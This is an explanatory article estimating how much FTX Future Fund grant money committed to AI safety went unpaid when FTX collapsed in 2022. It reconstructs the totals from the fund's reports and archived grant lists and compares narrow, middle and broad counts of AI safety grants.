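# How much FTX Future Fund money for AI safety went unpaid when FTX collapsed

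## The Future Fund, its grants and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his business partners. It stopped work in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, leaving many grants unpaid. AI safety, the effort to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence, was one of the fund's main interests, so some of the unpaid money was almost certainly meant for that field. The amount is hard to establish because no public list shows how much of each promised grant the fund paid.

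### Who paid for the fund and who ran it

Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019 with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. He also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Ray (2022), in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, put Bankman-Fried's stake at about 75% of the company behind the main exchange and about 90% of Alameda. The Future Fund disclosed no endowment. It depended on the wealth of the same few people, and when their companies failed, its staff had no separate money to keep paying grants.

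The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which also ran FTX Climate and FTX Community. The EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* entry dates the foundation to February 2021. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's primary funder, with major contributions from Wang, Singh and Alameda's Caroline Ellison.

The foundation's legal form was unclear. WBEZ (2022), a Chicago public radio station, asked the foundation over several months where it was registered and whether it was tax-exempt, and got no answer. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that FTX's representatives later declined to tell Reuters whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. Ray's declaration lists a related body, FTX Philanthropy Inc., among the companies outside the bankruptcy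 filing, with about $10.9 million in cash, but doesn't connect that cash to Future Fund grants.

Bankman-Fried also gave money separately from the Future Fund. Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation he had with his brother Gabe, awarded $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica. Press coverage of the collapse often grouped all this giving together, so a figure for "FTX philanthropy" may cover much more than the Future Fund.

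Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the large foundation Open Philanthropy, was the fund's chief executive. The launch team also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Avital Balwit joined by June. The team said at the launch that it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. These were targets with no named recipients, and they created no debts.

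### Three routes to a grant

Anyone could apply to the open call, which ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022 and set no upper limit on requests. It drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, or about 4%, according to its June 2022 progress report. One successful applicant was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, whose $1.5 million grant was for work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The staff found the call slow and distracting, and in June they had no plans to run another in the next few months.

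The FTX Future Fund gave outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, from which they could recommend grants. About 20 people took part in a pilot in late February, and by early April there were more than 100 regrantors. Another group, called "grant recommenders", had no budget but could submit proposals on a short form. The fund made the final decision on every grant. It said that regrantors were not its employees and could not speak for it, and that staff would screen each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest before the fund arranged payment. Screening usually took no more than 72 hours.

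This programme's grants varied enormously in size. Ought received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model, while more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. This affects the unpaid total because a research grant that runs for years can leave far more to pay later than a summer stipend does.

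Staff also chose some projects themselves, without an application round or a regrantor. These staff-led grants were few and often large. The fund awarded $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, to pass on to research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and similar causes. It awarded $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. By June 2022, the fund had counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across the three streams.

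### From recommendation to payment

Beckstead (2022) described the fund's review process in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, partly to answer complaints that the fund was spending carelessly. Every grant began with a recommendation from a staff member or a regrantor. A staff member then looked for red flags and, where necessary, asked colleagues to consider legal risks, publicity and possible harm to other funders' work. Technical experts reviewed the proposal if the subject called for it. Another staff member had to endorse the grant before it went to an independent review for final signoff. For regrants, the checks concentrated on possible downsides.

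A grant is best treated as committed from the fund's final signoff, since a regrantor's encouragement did not bind the fund. Once the fund had approved a grant for a named recipient and counted it in its totals, the grant was committed, whether or not any of the money had been paid.

The fund listed many of its grants on its website. It updated the list quarterly, Bloomberg News reported, and an update was due when FTX collapsed, so grants from the last months could be missing. The list could also contain grants that recipients never accepted. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, received an offer of $485,000 in May 2022 for work on bioweapon security, decided not to finalise it and asked the fund to remove the entry. The fund's June report nonetheless named a MITRE project among its open-call grants. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down an offer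 of $7.5 million after its own checks. Neither organisation lost anything in the collapse, so counting their grants as unpaid would overstate the shortfall by almost $8 million.

After approval, a recipient might wait months for the money. Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 after being approved for a $158,000 grant. Howcroft reported that the money had not come by November, though Kettnaker expected it in time for the first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none and left on 1 February, with the whole grant still unpaid. The health charity 1Day Sooner, by contrast, received $350,000 in August and told Bloomberg News in November that it had not spent any of it.

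Future Fund grants did not always arrive under the fund's name. An earlier $25,000 grant to 1Day Sooner was wired by North Dimension Inc., one of the more than 130 companies in the bankruptcy. Ray reported that the FTX companies had no central control of their cash and no accurate list of their bank accounts. Adding up the fund's payments would therefore mean searching the accounts of several companies, including some whose names did not suggest philanthropy.

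Large grants could also be paid in instalments. The clearest examples come from Bankman-Fried's other giving. The FTX Foundation pledged at least $1 million to Equity and Transformation, a Chicago non-profit, for a basic income programme for people who had been in prison. The non-profit received a first instalment of just over $393,000 but never received the remaining $600,000-plus. Fortune (2022) reported on 14 November that ProPublica had received the first part of its $5 million grant in February 2022, and that the parts due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It is less clear how often the Future Fund itself split its payments. If it did so for most of its multi-year grants, much of that money was still unpaid in November, even where the recipient had already started work.

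The June report listed some commitments as maximums, including up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a summer course in machine learning and AI safety, and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI researchers. A project that cost less than its maximum might never have drawn the full amount, so part of the committed sum could go unpaid without leaving any grantee short of money.

### The resignation and the bankruptcy

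On Thursday 10 November 2022 the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX Digital Markets, a local company that employed some of FTX's executives and staff. The Future Fund team resigned the same day. At about 4:30 the next morning, New York time, Bankman-Fried agreed to give up control of his companies. Ray, who had managed several of the largest corporate failures in history, became chief executive and authorised their filing under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganise under court supervision. One more FTX company filed on 14 November.

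The staff more likely announced their resignations on 10 November than on 11 November, the date Howcroft gave. Fortune (2022) reported on 11 November that the team had resigned on Thursday, 10 November, and Equity and Transformation learned of the resignations by email that same Thursday.

In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the Future Fund. They said it looked likely that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They apologised to grantees and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities.

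The letter is the best evidence that a shortfall existed, since its signatories had run the grantmaking and used the word "committed". It does not establish the shortfall's size, because they gave no total, named no grants and did not separate AI safety from the fund's other causes. They were also forecasting the shortfall, and said they did not yet have a full picture of what had gone wrong.

In the letter, former staff reported that the fund would probably be unable to pay, but they did not cancel any grants. Equity and Transformation had a similar experience. On 10 November, the foundation's team told it that a proposal was with the leadership and that an update would follow. Later that day it received a second email reporting that the entire team had resigned, and by early December it had heard nothing more. The grants lapsed because nobody was left to pay them, and no known letter, news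 report or recipient's account shows the Future Fund formally revoking a grant because of the collapse.

In September 2022 Vipul Naik, commenting under the fund's launch announcement, asked what had happened to a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities. The grant had been listed on the fund's website on 31 August but was no longer there. Its removal alone does not show whether the fund withdrew the grant, the recipient declined it, or someone corrected a mistake.

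### Unpaid, revoked, returned and merely expected

People can mean quite different sums when they describe what grantees lost in the collapse. An unpaid commitment, such as Kettnaker's $158,000, is money that the fund had approved for a named recipient but had not sent by the time FTX failed. A revoked commitment is one that the funder expressly withdrew. There is no confirmed case of this, so there is no basis for a separate total.

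Grants that were paid and later returned were a real loss to charities, but they do not belong in the total of unpaid commitments. Some recipients gave money back for ethical reasons or because they feared a clawback, the recovery of past payments for the benefit of creditors. In February 2023, the University of Toronto was preparing to return in full an FTX research grant of nearly US$500,000 (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). According to the court examiner's report, which Molly quoted on the EA Forum, the bankrupt companies had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group.

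People also had reason to expect money that nobody had promised. This included most of the fund's $1 billion upper target and the unused regranting budgets. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting, but by mid-June regrantors had made only about $31 million of grants, and more than half of them had made none. The June report also mentioned about $25 million of grants that the fund was likely to make soon but whose details it had not settled. Any that the staff later approved became commitments. The rest remained plans, even if somebody had already hired a researcher in expectation of the money.

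With the expectations left out and the declined grants removed, the accounting is simple:

**committed = paid + unpaid**

Suppose the fund approved $300,000 for an AI safety researcher, in three yearly instalments of $100,000, and the first arrived in August 2022. When FTX collapsed, the fund had committed $300,000 and paid $100,000, leaving $200,000 unpaid. The unpaid amount would still be $200,000 if the researcher returned the first instalment in 2023 or had hoped for a fourth year of funding. If the researcher had turned the grant down, all three figures would be zero, even if the website still showed $300,000.

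Subtracting payments from commitments also gives the unpaid amount for the fund as a whole, provided that both totals cover the same grants up to the same date. Subtracting payments made up to November from commitments made up to June would understate the unpaid amount, because some of those payments would be for grants approved over the summer.

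## What the fund itself reported

The Future Fund described the scale of its giving three times in 2022. It announced a target in February, published a breakdown of its grants in June, and later posted a total, dated 1 September, on its website. Only the June breakdown shows how much went to artificial intelligence.

### The launch target

On 28 February, Beckstead and colleagues set a target of at least $100 million for the year, and "potentially a lot more, depending on how many outstanding opportunities we find". The fund approved more than $100 million in grants within four months, but never came near the $1 billion it had called possible.

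Some later descriptions present the target as a promise. The Longterm Wiki, which keeps an archived copy of the announcement, summarises it as saying that the fund "committed to deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", but the announcement describes only plans.

### Grants approved by mid-June

In its June update, the FTX Future Fund sorted its 262 grants and investments by funding stream and by area of interest. The table combines the two. The percentages are approximate because they are based on the fund's rounded amounts.

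| Funding stream | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money | AI share of grants | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 36% | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 22% | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 4% | 7% |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 29% | 15% |

AI had more grants than any other area but ranked third by dollar amount, behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biological risk and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million).

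The AI amounts for the three streams add up to $21 million, but the fund gave the total as $20 million. Rounding explains the difference. For example, grants of $10.7 million, $4.8 million and $4.7 million would round to 11, 5 and 5, while their sum of $20.2 million would round to 20. The fund also put the open call at about $26 million in its summary and $27 million further down, which rounding does not explain. The higher figure is probably right, because with $26 million the three streams would add up to only $130 million, a little too far below $132 million for rounding to explain.

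The average AI grant was about $263,000, roughly half the overall average of $504,000. The gap comes mostly from the staff-led stream, where grants averaged $2.9 million and only one of the 25 was for AI. Within the regranting programme, AI grants were about the same size as the rest, averaging $183,000 compared with $185,000 for all grants. Outside the staff-led stream, AI received about a quarter of the money.

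Three grants probably account for more than half of the AI total. Ought's $5 million for Elicit was a regrant, Lionel Levine's $1.5 million for alignment theory came through the open call, and the single staff-led AI grant was worth about $5 million. The fund did not say which area it counted Ought's grant under, but it justified the grant as a contribution to research on alignment risk. Regrants in the nearest alternative area, "Epistemic Institutions", totaled only $4 million, too little to include a $5 million grant.

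The other 73 AI grants totaled about $8.5 million, or some $116,000 each on average. Many were much smaller, such as Andi Peng's $42,600 for salary and computing costs in alignment research, or Thomas Kwa's $37,500 for research on AI safety. If the fund had paid the three large grants in full by November, at most about $8.5 million of the June AI money could have remained unpaid. If it had paid none of the three, at least $11.5 million would have been unpaid.

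The fund did not name the recipient of the staff-led AI grant in the update. The only $5 million grant among its staff-led examples went to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to high school students. That grant fits better under "Empowering Exceptional People", where staff-led grants also totalled $5 million. The fund listed only some of its staff-led projects, and it probably left out the AI grant. It also left out at least one multi-million-dollar project on biological risk, since staff-led spending in that area came to $18 million, of which $10 million was an investment in HelixNano, a company working on a Covid-19 vaccine.

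The AI row is only an approximate measure of AI safety grants. The grant counts for the eleven areas add up to exactly 262, so the fund filed each grant under only one heading. AI safety work inside a broader grant would therefore not appear in the AI row. For example, the staff-led "Other" row contains a single $15 million grant, evidently to Longview Philanthropy, and the AI row would not include any part of it that Longview passed on to AI projects. The AI row could also include projects with a looser connection to catastrophic risk. One $500,000 regrant went to the Public Editor Project, which combined human feedback and machine learning to label misinformation and reasoning errors in news articles. The fund did not say whether it counted that regrant as AI.

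The update also broke the grants down by size, though not separately for AI. The 119 grants under $50,000 totaled $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, about 83% of all the money granted. Sixteen of those large grants, worth $71 million, were staff-led. The fund-wide shortfall therefore depends mainly on how much of the large grants the fund had paid before it collapsed.

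### Regranting budgets

When the Future Fund (2022) announced the regranting programme, it expected to give most regrantors between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use over about six months. By mid-June, roughly $70 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them was still unused.

None of that $70 million was a commitment, since a regrantor with an untouched $500,000 budget had not yet found a recipient. The amount left over is also uncertain, because the fund gave some very active regrantors more money after they used up their first budgets.

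In one part of its June update, the fund described the programme as a trial lasting until the end of September, and in another part, until October. It planned to review the results then and decide whether to continue. Some of the unused budgets may therefore have expired before FTX collapsed.

Counting the regrantors' unused $70 million as lost grants would badly distort the AI figure. If regrantors had kept putting 35% of their money into AI, that $70 million would have produced about $24 million of AI grants, more than the fund had approved for AI across all three streams by June. AI researchers might well have received that money if FTX had not collapsed.

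Regrantors also earned pay based on the volume and quality of their grantmaking, part of which depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had started. The fund did not say whether its $132 million included this pay. Any pay outstanding in November would have been owed to the regrantors for their work, separate from the unpaid grants.

### The September total

Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million as of 1 September. This total is harder to interpret because it may leave out money promised by the fund's regrantors. A month earlier, the cryptocurrency news outlet ChainCatcher reported in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) that the fund's staff had committed more than $160 million and its regrantors had promised over $50 million more.

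If the $160 million covered all grants, including regrants, the fund had added about $28 million since mid-June, close to the $25 million in further grants it had said in June were likely to come soon. If the figure excluded regrants, open-call and staff-led grants would have grown from $100 million to $160 million in about eleven weeks, while regrants grew by about $20 million.

The website's layout makes ChainCatcher's version more likely. Grants and regrants had separate pages, so a total on the grants page could easily have left out the regrants. Vipul Naik, who asked about the missing Charity Entrepreneurship grant under the launch post by Beckstead and colleagues, took the grants page to exclude regrants. Naik expected every grant on it to be either open-call or staff-led, and asked why one to Michael Robkin appeared under neither heading.

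An increase of $60 million would be surprising, however, because the open call had closed in March and the staff said in June that they would continue staff-led grantmaking "in the background" while they concentrated on new funding models. The public lists of grants don't settle the matter. One reply to *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022) put their total at $132,745,920, well below either version.

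The $210 million figure is somewhat more likely to be right, mainly because ChainCatcher gave separate amounts for staff and regrantors and attributed both to the fund. But its report is a brief trade-press item, so $160 million should remain the lower figure. The choice matters a good deal for AI safety, because by June the share of regrantors' money that had gone to AI was more than twice the share for the fund as a whole.

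### The AI prizes

On 23 September, less than seven weeks before they resigned, the fund's staff announced a competition for research on the future of AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million. The staff wanted outsiders to test the beliefs behind their AI grantmaking, and published some of those beliefs as probabilities. They saw a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, describing AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour. If AGI arrived by 2070, they saw a 15% chance that loss of control would lead to human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential.

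An entrant who moved the staff's estimate far enough would win $500,000. For the 2043 forecast, this meant moving it down to 10% or up to 45%. The $1.5 million prizes required moving it below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for work that became the standard reference on one of the questions or the standard critique of the fund's position.

Most of the prize money offered to AI safety researchers depended on the fund's own judgment. The fund had the final say on every award, although it had promised to add some prizes if an independent panel of forecasters recommended them. It also reserved the right to change or discontinue the prizes after 23 December. FTX collapsed while the competition was still open and before any winner had been announced.

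One part of the offer came closer to a commitment. The fund said it would give $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of the next three to ten. Unless someone won a larger prize, it would award at least six of these prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total. Somebody would presumably have received that money, but the winners were still unknown in November, so it does not count as a commitment to a named recipient. Including it would make little difference to a shortfall that probably ran to millions of dollars.

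After resigning, Beckstead added a note to the announcement in a personal capacity, saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. He encouraged contestants to save their work for a similar competition that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023.

Other prizes do belong in the committed total, because the fund had approved grants for those specific projects, even though the winners were not yet known. By June, regrantors had provided $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden flaws that make a neural network change its behaviour under certain conditions. They had also provided $30,000 in prize money for papers on making computer vision systems harder to fool.

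### Approved money and paid money

The fund did not say in any of its reports how much it had paid. Its June figures must have included more than money already sent, since they evidently covered the grant that MITRE never finalised, even though the fund wrote of grants it had "made" and applications it had "funded".

The length of a grant would give some idea of how much remained to be paid, but the fund published few such details. It said that $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists would support two staff members working on high-skill immigration and AI policy for three years. The update gives no payment schedule for this grant or any other. About two-thirds of the money would still have been outstanding in November if the fund paid it annually, and none if the fund paid it all at the start.

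Journalists nevertheless reported approved grants as money paid. In April 2023, Howcroft wrote that the fund "had spent $132 million", which was the June update's total for approved grants. But the Future Fund staff's resignation letter suggests that some of that money went unpaid. None of the fund's reports contains the estimate of $90 million unpaid that circulated after the collapse.

In the September prize announcement, the staff acknowledged that entrants might doubt the impartiality of people who had "spent tens of millions of dollars funding this area", meaning AI. This is weak evidence of how much the fund had paid. The staff were explaining why they wanted independent judges, and the phrase described the people running the competition. One of them had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety. The amount could easily include money from before the Future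 Fund existed, or grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

According to the fund's own figures, at most about $20 million of the AI grants approved by mid-June went unpaid. The figures give no useful lower limit. Grants approved between mid-June and November would raise the upper limit, but the fund published no breakdown by area for those months.

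## Totals rebuilt from the archived grant lists

Each entry on the Future Fund's public lists of grants and regrants gave a recipient, an amount and a sentence or two about the work. After the collapse, outsiders used these lists to estimate the fund's total commitments and the share for AI safety. The lists don't record payments, so the unpaid amount can't be calculated from them alone.

### The surviving copies

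The website stayed online for about a month after the fund's staff resigned. According to *FTX Future Fund's website is down, ftx.tghp.co.uk still seems to work* (vipulnaik, 2022), the Internet Archive last saved a working copy on 12 December 2022, and by 16 December every page returned an error. An older version was still available from the web design company that had apparently built the site. Another forum user, Aleks_K, replied that this version was dated June 2022, while the official site was dated September and showed a higher total.

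A machine-readable copy dated 27 July 2022 probably preserves the June version. It contains 112 entries worth $91,262,680, of which 46 are regrants worth $14.5 million and the other 66 are worth $76.8 million. Seven entries, worth $18 million together, were investments in companies, mostly developers of vaccines and other medical technology. Every entry has the same date, which must be the day someone made the copy, so the file doesn't show when the fund approved each grant.

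The July copy is far from complete. Comparing it by grant size with the mid-June totals in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) shows which grant sizes account for the gap.

| Size of grant | Approved by mid-June | Listed on the July copy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 grants, $2M | 14 grants, $0.5M |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 grants, $20M | 69 grants, $15.1M |
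| $500,000 or more | 41 grants, $109M | 29 grants, $75.7M |
| Total | 262 grants, $132M | 112 grants, $91.3M |

Most of the missing grants were small. The smallest regrant on the list was $25,000, so the list includes none of the summer stipends for university students. But twelve large grants, half of them regrants, account for about $33 million of the $41 million gap. One of the twelve was the unnamed staff-led AI grant of about $5 million.

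The fund left out some grants that it had announced elsewhere. In the June update, Beckstead and colleagues named a $200,000 regrant to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for a programming language used in estimation, but the July copy has no entry for it. The fund gave no explanation, though it may have been waiting for recipients to agree to publicity or for the paperwork to be finished.

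### Why the September lists add up to the June total

In December 2022 Ben Smith asked on the EA Forum whether the public lists were complete. Smith linked to Internet Archive copies from 24 October and 1 November, and expected the real number of grants to be higher. Marcus Abramovitch replied that the lists were probably complete and came to around $100 million. About four hours later Abramovitch posted a total of $132,745,920, without showing the calculation.

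That is almost the same as the $132 million that the fund had approved by mid-June, but the match is most likely a coincidence. The July copy of the lists totals only $91.3 million, so if Abramovitch added correctly, the lists later grew by about $41.5 million. Some of that money was for grants approved after June, and some was probably for earlier grants that the fund had not yet published.

The lists had never covered all of the fund's grants, which explains how they could add up to $133 million when the fund said on the same website that it had awarded $160 million. In July they covered about 69% of the money approved by mid-June. If they still covered 69% in September, the true total would have been about $192 million, which is closer to the $210 million that ChainCatcher reported for staff grants and regrants together than to $160 million. The evidence is weak, since the fund could easily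 have caught up on publishing its grants over the summer.

Recipient counts also suggest that the $160 million total may leave out regrants. Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), an agency story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, put the fund's commitments at more than $160 million to over 110 non-profits by the end of September. Bloomberg News counted roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website. The Journal's figures may have covered only the main grants page, which would exclude the regrants. The Journal may instead have counted organisations but not individuals, in which case its lower count doesn't show whether the $160 million included regrants.

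The September lists left out either $27 million or $77 million of grants, depending on which total is right. An estimate of AI safety funding based only on the lists will exclude any of those grants that were for AI safety.

### McAleese's estimate for AI safety

Stephen McAleese, who compiled an overview of AI safety funding, used the fund's grants database to estimate that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. McAleese put the figure for February to June at about $20 million. McAleese described both amounts as donations, but warned that the fund's total could be too high if many grants were never fulfilled. Both figures are therefore estimates of the money committed, not the money paid to recipients.

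It is unclear what period the $32 million estimate covers. McAleese described it as running to August, but also had a rule excluding grants made after 1 August, mistakenly believing that recipients had to return money given after 11 August. If McAleese applied that rule strictly, the estimate stops at the end of July. Doing so would have required approval dates, which the July copy lacks. McAleese may instead have counted every AI safety grant on the September lists, in which case the estimate runs to about the end of August.

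The two figures imply that AI safety received another $12 million after June. If the fund's overall total rose from $132 million to $160 million, 43% of the new money went to AI safety. By mid-June, AI had received only 15% of all the money and 35% of the money granted by regrantors.

The fund may have moved sharply towards AI over the summer. Its staff were thinking about the subject, since they announced the AI Worldview Prize in September. But if the fund's total had reached $210 million, AI safety's share would not have risen over the summer. It would have been $12 million out of $78 million, or 15%, the same as before. The match may be a coincidence, because McAleese worked from the published lists, which came to much less than $210 million.

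The two estimates may also be based on different definitions. McAleese's $20 million matches the amount the fund had filed under "Artificial Intelligence" by mid-June, and McAleese probably took it from there. The $32 million came from McAleese's own classification of individual grants. If so, the difference between the two would include both new grants and old grants that McAleese classified differently.

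McAleese defined AI safety as research aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and excluded work on problems such as privacy and fairness. McAleese's examples included the ML Safety Scholars course and AI Impacts' survey of researchers, neither of which is strictly alignment research. Including or excluding such projects changes the total by millions of dollars.

### Three counts of AI safety grants

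The July copy has enough detail to measure that difference. The narrow count includes technical alignment research and AI governance. The middle count adds AI forecasting, training and public outreach, plus three grants in which AI was one of two main subjects. The table lists every grant in both counts, with the smallest individual awards combined.

| Recipient or project | Amount | Type of recipient | Regrant? | Count |
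|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | University | No | Narrow |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | University | No | Narrow |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | University | No | Narrow |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | University | No | Narrow |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | University | No | Narrow |
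| Inverse scaling prize | $250,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
| ALTER, mathematics researcher | $200,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
| MineRL BASALT competition | $155,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia | $100,000 | University | No | Narrow |
| Prometheus Science Bowl | $100,000 | Organisation | No | Narrow |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
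| Adversarial robustness prizes | $30,000 | Organisation | Yes | Narrow |
| Seven individuals, $28,000 to $50,000 each | $267,600 | Individual | Yes | Narrow |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | University | Yes | Middle |
| ALTER, general support | $320,000 | Organisation | No | Middle |
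| Brian Christian, book on human values and AI | $300,000 | Individual | No | Middle |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Organisation | No | Middle |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| Peter Hrosso, language models and prediction markets | $230,000 | Individual | No | Middle |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Organisation | No | Middle |
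| Siddharth Hiregowdara, introductory materials | $100,000 | Individual | No | Middle |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| AI safety summer residency | $60,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |
| AI risk public materials competition | $40,000 | Organisation | Yes | Middle |

"Organisation" here includes contests and training programmes. ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, is a research and advocacy group.

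The broad count adds a quarter of the money for building the effective altruism movement, on the assumption that some of the people it attracted would later work on AI safety. The eleven entries that mention effective altruism in the recipient's name or the description of the work total $18.2 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million of this for conferences, student groups and online resources. The figure of a quarter is also an assumption, based on AI's approximate share of the fund's open-call and regranted money by June. Raising or lowering it by ten percentage points would change the broad count by $1.8 million.

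The Future Fund also gave $3.9 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker that often supports people entering AI safety research. This grant belongs in the middle and broad counts but does not appear on the July copy.

| Count | Entries on the July copy | Amount | Share of the July copy | Amount with the Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | $9.7M | 11% | $9.7M |
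| Middle | 34 | $13.7M | 15% | $17.6M |
| Broad | 45 | $18.3M | 20% | $22.2M |

Counting the full $3.9 million grant to the Long-Term Future Fund probably overstates the amount for AI safety, since McAleese estimates that about half of that fund's spending since 2017 was for AI safety. Counting half of the grant would lower the middle count to $15.7 million.

The narrow count includes Ought's $5 million for Elicit. The fund argued that Elicit would help people supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning as well as their answers. If a reader considers Elicit mainly a software product and excludes it, the narrow count falls to $4.7 million. No other decision about a single AI grant changes the count by more than $1.5 million.

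Of the three counts, the middle one is closest to how the fund sorted its grants. It includes 13 grants worth $5.2 million outside the regranting programme, while the fund had filed 15 open-call grants worth about $5 million under AI in June. It also includes 21 regrants worth $8.5 million, compared with the fund's 60 worth $11 million. The 39 or so missing regrants would average roughly $60,000, which is consistent with the fund having left many small awards off its website. Adding these regrants and the unnamed $5 million staff-led grant brings the middle count to about $21 million, close to the $20 million in the June update.

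The broad count leaves out some grants that could have been included. The largest is the $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, whose description does not mention AI. If Longview had planned to pass on a tenth of the money to AI safety projects, the count would rise by $1.5 million. EffiSciences, a French group that promoted research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change, received $135,000, too little to affect the result. The count also excludes $500,000 for the Public Editor Project because the project has little to do with the risks of advanced AI.

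These counts could account for most of McAleese's $32 million. The middle count on the July copy gives $13.7 million. Another $6 million or so would come from AI grants that the fund had approved by June but published later, and $3.9 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The remaining $8 million or so could have come from new AI grants over the summer or from counting more of the existing grants as AI safety. That amount would be 29% of the fund's new money if the total rose to $160 million and 10% if it rose to $210 million, and neither share would have required a dramatic change in the fund's priorities.

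This reconstruction works only if the fund added the missing June grants to its website by September. If it didn't, McAleese must have found much more new AI money or used a much broader definition. The $32 million is therefore a plausible estimate for commitments up to August, but it probably includes a lot of money for training, outreach and regranting. It would be much too high for alignment research and governance alone.

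### Who the recipients were

Organisations received almost two-thirds of the money in the middle count, mostly through regrantors. The split below uses the 34 entries in the July copy, so it leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund.

| Type of recipient | Regrants | Other grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations and projects | 13 grants, $7.9M | 4 grants, $0.9M | 17 grants, $8.8M |
| Universities | 1 grant, $0.4M | 6 grants, $3.7M | 7 grants, $4.0M |
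| Individuals | 7 grants, $0.3M | 3 grants, $0.6M | 10 grants, $0.9M |
| Total | 21 grants, $8.5M | 13 grants, $5.2M | 34 grants, $13.7M |

Ought accounts for more than half of the organisations' money. Without Ought, their total would be $3.8 million, slightly less than the universities' total. The "University" category covers grants for work by a named academic or student at a university, although the list does not always make clear whether the university or the researcher would receive the money. The fund did describe Levine's grant as going to Cornell.

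The ten individuals were due only about $900,000 in total, and the three largest awards made up $630,000 of that. Losing even a small grant, though, could mean losing several months' salary. The list is least complete for this group because the fund left out many of its smallest regrants. But grants under $50,000 made up only about $2 million of the mid-June total across all causes, so an estimate of the unpaid AI safety money can be wrong about nearly all of these people and still be close to the right total.

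Only three of the 34 grants had descriptions that clearly gave a term of more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' grant was for three years, Claudia Shi's was to pay for research assistants at Columbia over three years, and ALTER's was for between one and a half and three years of salary for a mathematics researcher. Together these grants were worth $1.3 million. Another six, worth about $709,000, were for a summer or for six months at most, so much of that work was probably over by November. The fund gave no term for most of the rest, including the two largest, to Ought and Levine.

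Six of the grants, worth $625,000 in total, were for competitions or prizes, including $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The entries don't show whether the fund had already sent the money to the organisers or planned to wait for the results. Organisers who already had the money could still pay the winners after FTX collapsed, but if the fund was waiting for results, the winners might have got nothing.

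### Declined and unlisted grants

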